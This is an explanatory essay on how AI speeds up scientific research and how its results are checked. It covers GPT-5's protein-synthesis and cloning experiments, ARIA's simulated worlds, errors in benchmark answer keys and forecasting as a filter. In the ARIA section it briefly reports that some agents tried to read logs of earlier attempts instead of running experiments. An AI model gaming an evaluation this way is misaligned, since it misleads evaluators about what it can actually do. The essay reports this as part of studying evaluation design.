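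Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 41% of respondents said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages, such as experiments and data collection. Among those who saved time using AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output.

The researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. A survey like this also can't show that AI caused the backlogs. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the team hadn't examined how good the untested hypotheses were. Records of actual use provide some evidence of checking. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists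 sent to ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and more often when the task needed more expertise.

The quality of the backlog matters because a noisy test works badly when few of the candidates are real. In the earlier screen of 1,000 compounds, the test passed 8 of the 10 that killed the bacterium (80%) and about 50 of the 990 that didn't (5%). If π is the share of candidates that work, the share of passes that are real is

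$$\frac{0.8\,\pi}{0.8\,\pi+0.05\,(1-\pi)}$$

which is about 14% when π is 1%.

If a model adds 9,000 candidates, of which only 10 work, the test will pass 16 real ones and about 499 false ones in total, so only 3% of the passes will be real. If the model's candidates were as good as the original ones, 14% of the passes would still be real, but the laboratory would have about 495 false leads to retest instead of 50. When 1% of candidates work, the test would have to pass fewer than one in a thousand of the false ones for 90% of its passes to be real.

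### A protein that glows

Automated laboratories make each test cheaper. Joy Jiao, who leads life sciences research at OpenAI, told Scientific American that designing the best experiment is hard to do and hard to verify. Her team and Ginkgo Bioworks therefore gave GPT-5 a task with an easily measured result. It had to make a green fluorescent protein as cheaply as possible by cell-free synthesis, which uses the contents of broken-open bacteria instead of living cells. The brighter the mixture glows, the more protein it contains.

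Robots mixed each recipe four times in plates with 384 small wells. Every plate also held controls and known amounts of the purified protein to calibrate the readings. Software rejected any design the robots couldn't carry out, and only 2 of the 480 plates GPT-5 designed had a basic flaw. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports more than 36,000 recipes in six rounds. The technical paper by Smith, Wong and colleagues, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, reports 29,527 in the six rounds and 36,000 in the whole project.

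The measure of success was the cost per gram of protein, which is the cost of a litre of the mixture divided by the grams of protein it yields. The previous best recipe, from Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford, cost $1,676 a litre and yielded 2.4 grams, which works out to $698 a gram. GPT-5's cheapest recipe yielded 3.04 grams a litre and cost $422 a gram, 40% less.

This result shows that one mixture makes one protein at a certain cost under certain conditions. The yield of 3.04 grams came from small tubes. The same recipe yielded 0.29 grams in the wells of a 384-well plate, where less oxygen probably reaches the mixture. Smith and colleagues also tried another of the best recipes on 12 other proteins, and only six were produced in large enough amounts to see on a gel.

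The number also doesn't show how much of the saving was due to GPT-5. After the third round, Ginkgo's staff improved the DNA and the bacterial extract, and the researchers gave GPT-5 internet access, data analysis tools and the Stanford paper. Performance then jumped, but nobody can say which of these changes mattered most because they were made together. The extract and DNA made up over 90% of the cost of the Stanford recipe, and the new recipes use less of both. The robots' standard procedure put a fixed amount of each into every well, so this part of the saving apparently came from the people who designed the procedure. GPT-5 still had to find a mixture that yielded more protein with less of these ingredients.

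GPT-5's explanations are harder to check than its recipes. In the last round, recipes containing spermidine, a small molecule found in cells, had a median yield of 0.253 grams per litre, compared with 0.131 for those without it. GPT-5 suggested that spermidine stabilises DNA and RNA and helps the cell's protein-making machinery. But GPT-5 may have added spermidine mainly to recipes that were already better for other reasons. Even if spermidine raises the yield, it could do so in some other way. Smith and colleagues say GPT-5's explanations are plausible but need further experiments.

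### Seventy-nine times as many clones

An earlier OpenAI experiment shows more clearly why an improvement is easier to check than a mechanism. *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes work with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, on molecular cloning. In this routine procedure, biologists join a gene to a ring of DNA and put the ring into bacteria, which copy it as they grow into colonies. GPT-5 proposed changes to the procedure, and people carried them out and gave it the results.

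The best combination produced 79 times as many correct clones from the same amount of DNA. Most of the gain came from a simple change, spinning the bacteria to the bottom of the tube and removing half the liquid before adding the DNA, which alone gave a 36-fold improvement. The more original idea, adding two proteins (RecA and gp32) to the joining step, gave a 2.6-fold improvement.

In the first screen, the researchers measured each of 44 joining reactions only once. If 44 identical reactions varied only by chance, along a bell curve, the best result would average about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean. When the researchers retested the top eight, many showed smaller effects than before. They then confirmed the final improvements in three independent experiments and sequenced the clones to check them.

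A side-by-side comparison also cancels many of the errors that would distort a single measurement. When a robot carried out one of GPT-5's early protocols, it produced only about a tenth as many colonies as people did. But its results with the standard protocol were similarly low, so the measured improvement was still 2.13-fold, close to the 2.39-fold people had measured. Such errors would not cancel in the same way in the protein project's comparison, because the Stanford figures came from a different laboratory with its own extract.

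OpenAI proposed that the 2.6-fold gain occurs because gp32 untangles the loose ends of DNA and RecA then helps matching ends find each other. Either protein alone made the reaction worse than the standard method, but the two together improved it, so the changes in temperature and timing can't be the whole explanation. However, the same pattern could appear if, for instance, the two proteins together mainly protected the loose ends from being cut back too far. The researchers could establish the improvement by counting colonies, but to establish the mechanism they would have to think of such alternatives and find experiments that distinguish between them.

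James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories are mostly limited to certain chemistry experiments and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Google DeepMind adds that automation can't make cells grow faster.

### Worlds with known rules

In a simulated world, a check can be almost as quick as in mathematics, because the programmer knows the rules. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) built five such worlds, covering chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and cause and effect. Each had about five hidden rules that don't hold on Earth, so a model couldn't just recall them. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes how Albert, an agent that can run on different language models, used simulated instruments for up to 24 hours to work out the rules.

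Albert found all five chemistry rules with GPT-5.5 but only two with Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the cause-and-effect world, it found every rule with Gemini 3.5 Flash and missed one with GPT-5.5. In each of the other three worlds, it found at most three of the five rules with either model. ARIA reports no scores for scientists.

A scoring method can overstate a model's ability even when the true rules are known. ARIA ran each model three times in each world and counted only the best run, so a model that solved a world in 30% of its runs would be credited with solving it about two times in three. ARIA also didn't deduct points for wrong rules, so an agent that submitted five correct rules and 20 false ones would get full marks, whereas in science somebody would have to test all 25 to find the correct ones.

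In early runs, some agents also tried to read the logs of previous attempts instead of working out the rules through experiments, so ARIA isolated the runs from one another. It has also kept the details of its worlds secret so that they don't end up in training data. Lean's kernel doesn't need to be secret, because knowing how it works doesn't help anyone prove a false theorem.

Other simulations are closer to real biology. *Measuring Scientific Capabilities of Language Models with a Systems Biology Dry Lab* (Duan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) introduced SciGym, which generates data from mathematical models of biological systems. An agent disturbs the simulated system, observes the response and tries to work out how the parts interact. The researchers tested six leading language models on 137 small systems. The stronger models did better, but all six did much worse as the systems became more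 complex.

Simulations can also show where in an investigation an agent goes wrong. *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on a hidden law with three variables. The model found the true law in all ten trials in which it measured at three or more values of one particular variable, but getting it to take those measurements was difficult. A scientist who prefers simple equations and tests only where the candidate equations disagree can miss a variable altogether. If none of the candidates contains the variable, they all predict that changing it will have no effect, so the scientist has no reason to test it. The study recommends spreading early measurements across untested ranges and then concentrating on unexpected results.

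Developers can use worlds like these to supply verifiable rewards in almost any quantity. But success in them shows only that an agent can recover rules somebody has written. GPT-5.5's much lower score on real equipment in AISLE suggests that a simulation can leave out a lot. Also, nobody working in a real laboratory is told that there are about five rules to find.

### Mistakes in the answer key

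For questions about the real world, people have to supply the stored answers. Humanity's Last Exam is a widely used benchmark of very hard questions in many subjects, written by experts for the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) describe a review in which question writers could answer objections. They estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the answers overall and about 18% of those in biology, chemistry and health. If one dissenting reviewer counts as disagreement, the figure is 25%.

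In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse used human reviewers and AI to check the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam against published literature. It concluded that about 29% were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The experts who originally reviewed the questions had spent only a few minutes on each and didn't have to check the answers fully. FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that had passed its own check. The 29% figure isn't final, since it also depends on reviewers' judgement and on what the literature contains.

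Errors in an answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose 10 of 100 stored answers are wrong, and a model never gives the same wrong answers. If the model answers half the questions correctly, 55 of its answers will be marked wrong, though 5 of those are right. If it answers 95% correctly, 14 or 15 will be marked wrong, and about two thirds of those will be right. Developers who trained the model on this key would mostly be penalising correct answers.

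In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), physics PhD students reviewed 250 model answers that graders had rejected and decided whether the fault lay with the question or its stored answer, with the grader, or with the model. Two students reviewed each of 196 answers and agreed on 71% of them, and a third review settled the rest. In 34 of the 56 disagreements, one student blamed the question or stored answer and the other blamed the grader, so both thought the model wasn't at fault.

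Experts agree less about open-ended work. When Miao and colleagues asked reviewers whether data analyses contained a major error, their agreement was only 0.30 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Given how often they found no major error, this means two reviewers gave the same verdict about 60% of the time. A majority vote produces one answer from such reviews, but that answer may depend on who the reviewers were.

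Reviewers can also agree because they have all missed the same thing. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) collects trials in which journals deliberately planted errors in manuscripts. In one, 221 reviewers found an average of two of the eight weaknesses. In another, 68% of 203 reviewers didn't notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. Training the reviewers helped only slightly. AI reviewers may miss similar problems. Agents that reviewed 72 student research projects reliably caught technical problems and errors in code and data, but missed problems of interpretation and context.

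The protein project allowed a small test of whether such grading predicts laboratory success. In the first three rounds, a language model playing the part of a senior scientist scored GPT-5's designs before the robots ran them. The best recipes came from high-scoring and low-scoring designs alike, and costs also fell in the two rounds when the researchers used no scores. In the last round, they graded GPT-5's reasoning with a rubric written by experts but had no comparison to show whether this helped.

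### Forecasts as a filter

Researchers can test a model without grading its reasoning by asking it to predict experimental results and waiting for the outcomes, as in EDB-Bio and Bio-Probe. A good score under a proper scoring rule shows that the model has predicted well on one kind of question, but it doesn't establish that any single claim is true. If a well-calibrated model gives each of many hypotheses an 80% chance of being true, about one in five will still be false.

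When most hypotheses are false, a system can earn a good Brier score by giving them all the same low probability, so a good score may not show that it can tell which are true. A single striking success can also mislead. Google DeepMind's essay begins with Co-Scientist matching Penadés's unpublished result, but the system offered five explanations for that problem. A track record would have to cover many problems and count the misses.

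Forecasts may be more useful for choosing which hypotheses to test. Suppose that in the screen of 1,000 compounds, a model's forecasts pick out 8 of the 10 that work, along with 99 of the 990 that don't, and the laboratory tests only those 107. If the errors in the forecasts and the laboratory test are independent, the results on average would be:

| Procedure | Compounds tested | Real ones that pass | False ones that pass | Share of passes that are real |
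|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test everything | 1,000 | 8 | 50 | 14% |
| Forecast first, then test | 107 | 6.4 | 5 | 56% |

The laboratory does about a tenth of the work and can put much more trust in a passing result, but it misses one or two useful compounds. It can do this only where earlier results have shown that the forecasts are good. If a treatment takes ten years to show its effect, researchers would have to wait ten years to score the first forecasts.

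Over time, the filter's mistakes can also go unnoticed. If the laboratory tests only the compounds the model ranks highly, it will never discover which of the others would have worked, and new training data will not include them. The laboratory could test some rejected compounds at random, but only 2 of the 893 rejected here work, so a random sample of 50 would miss both about nine times in ten.
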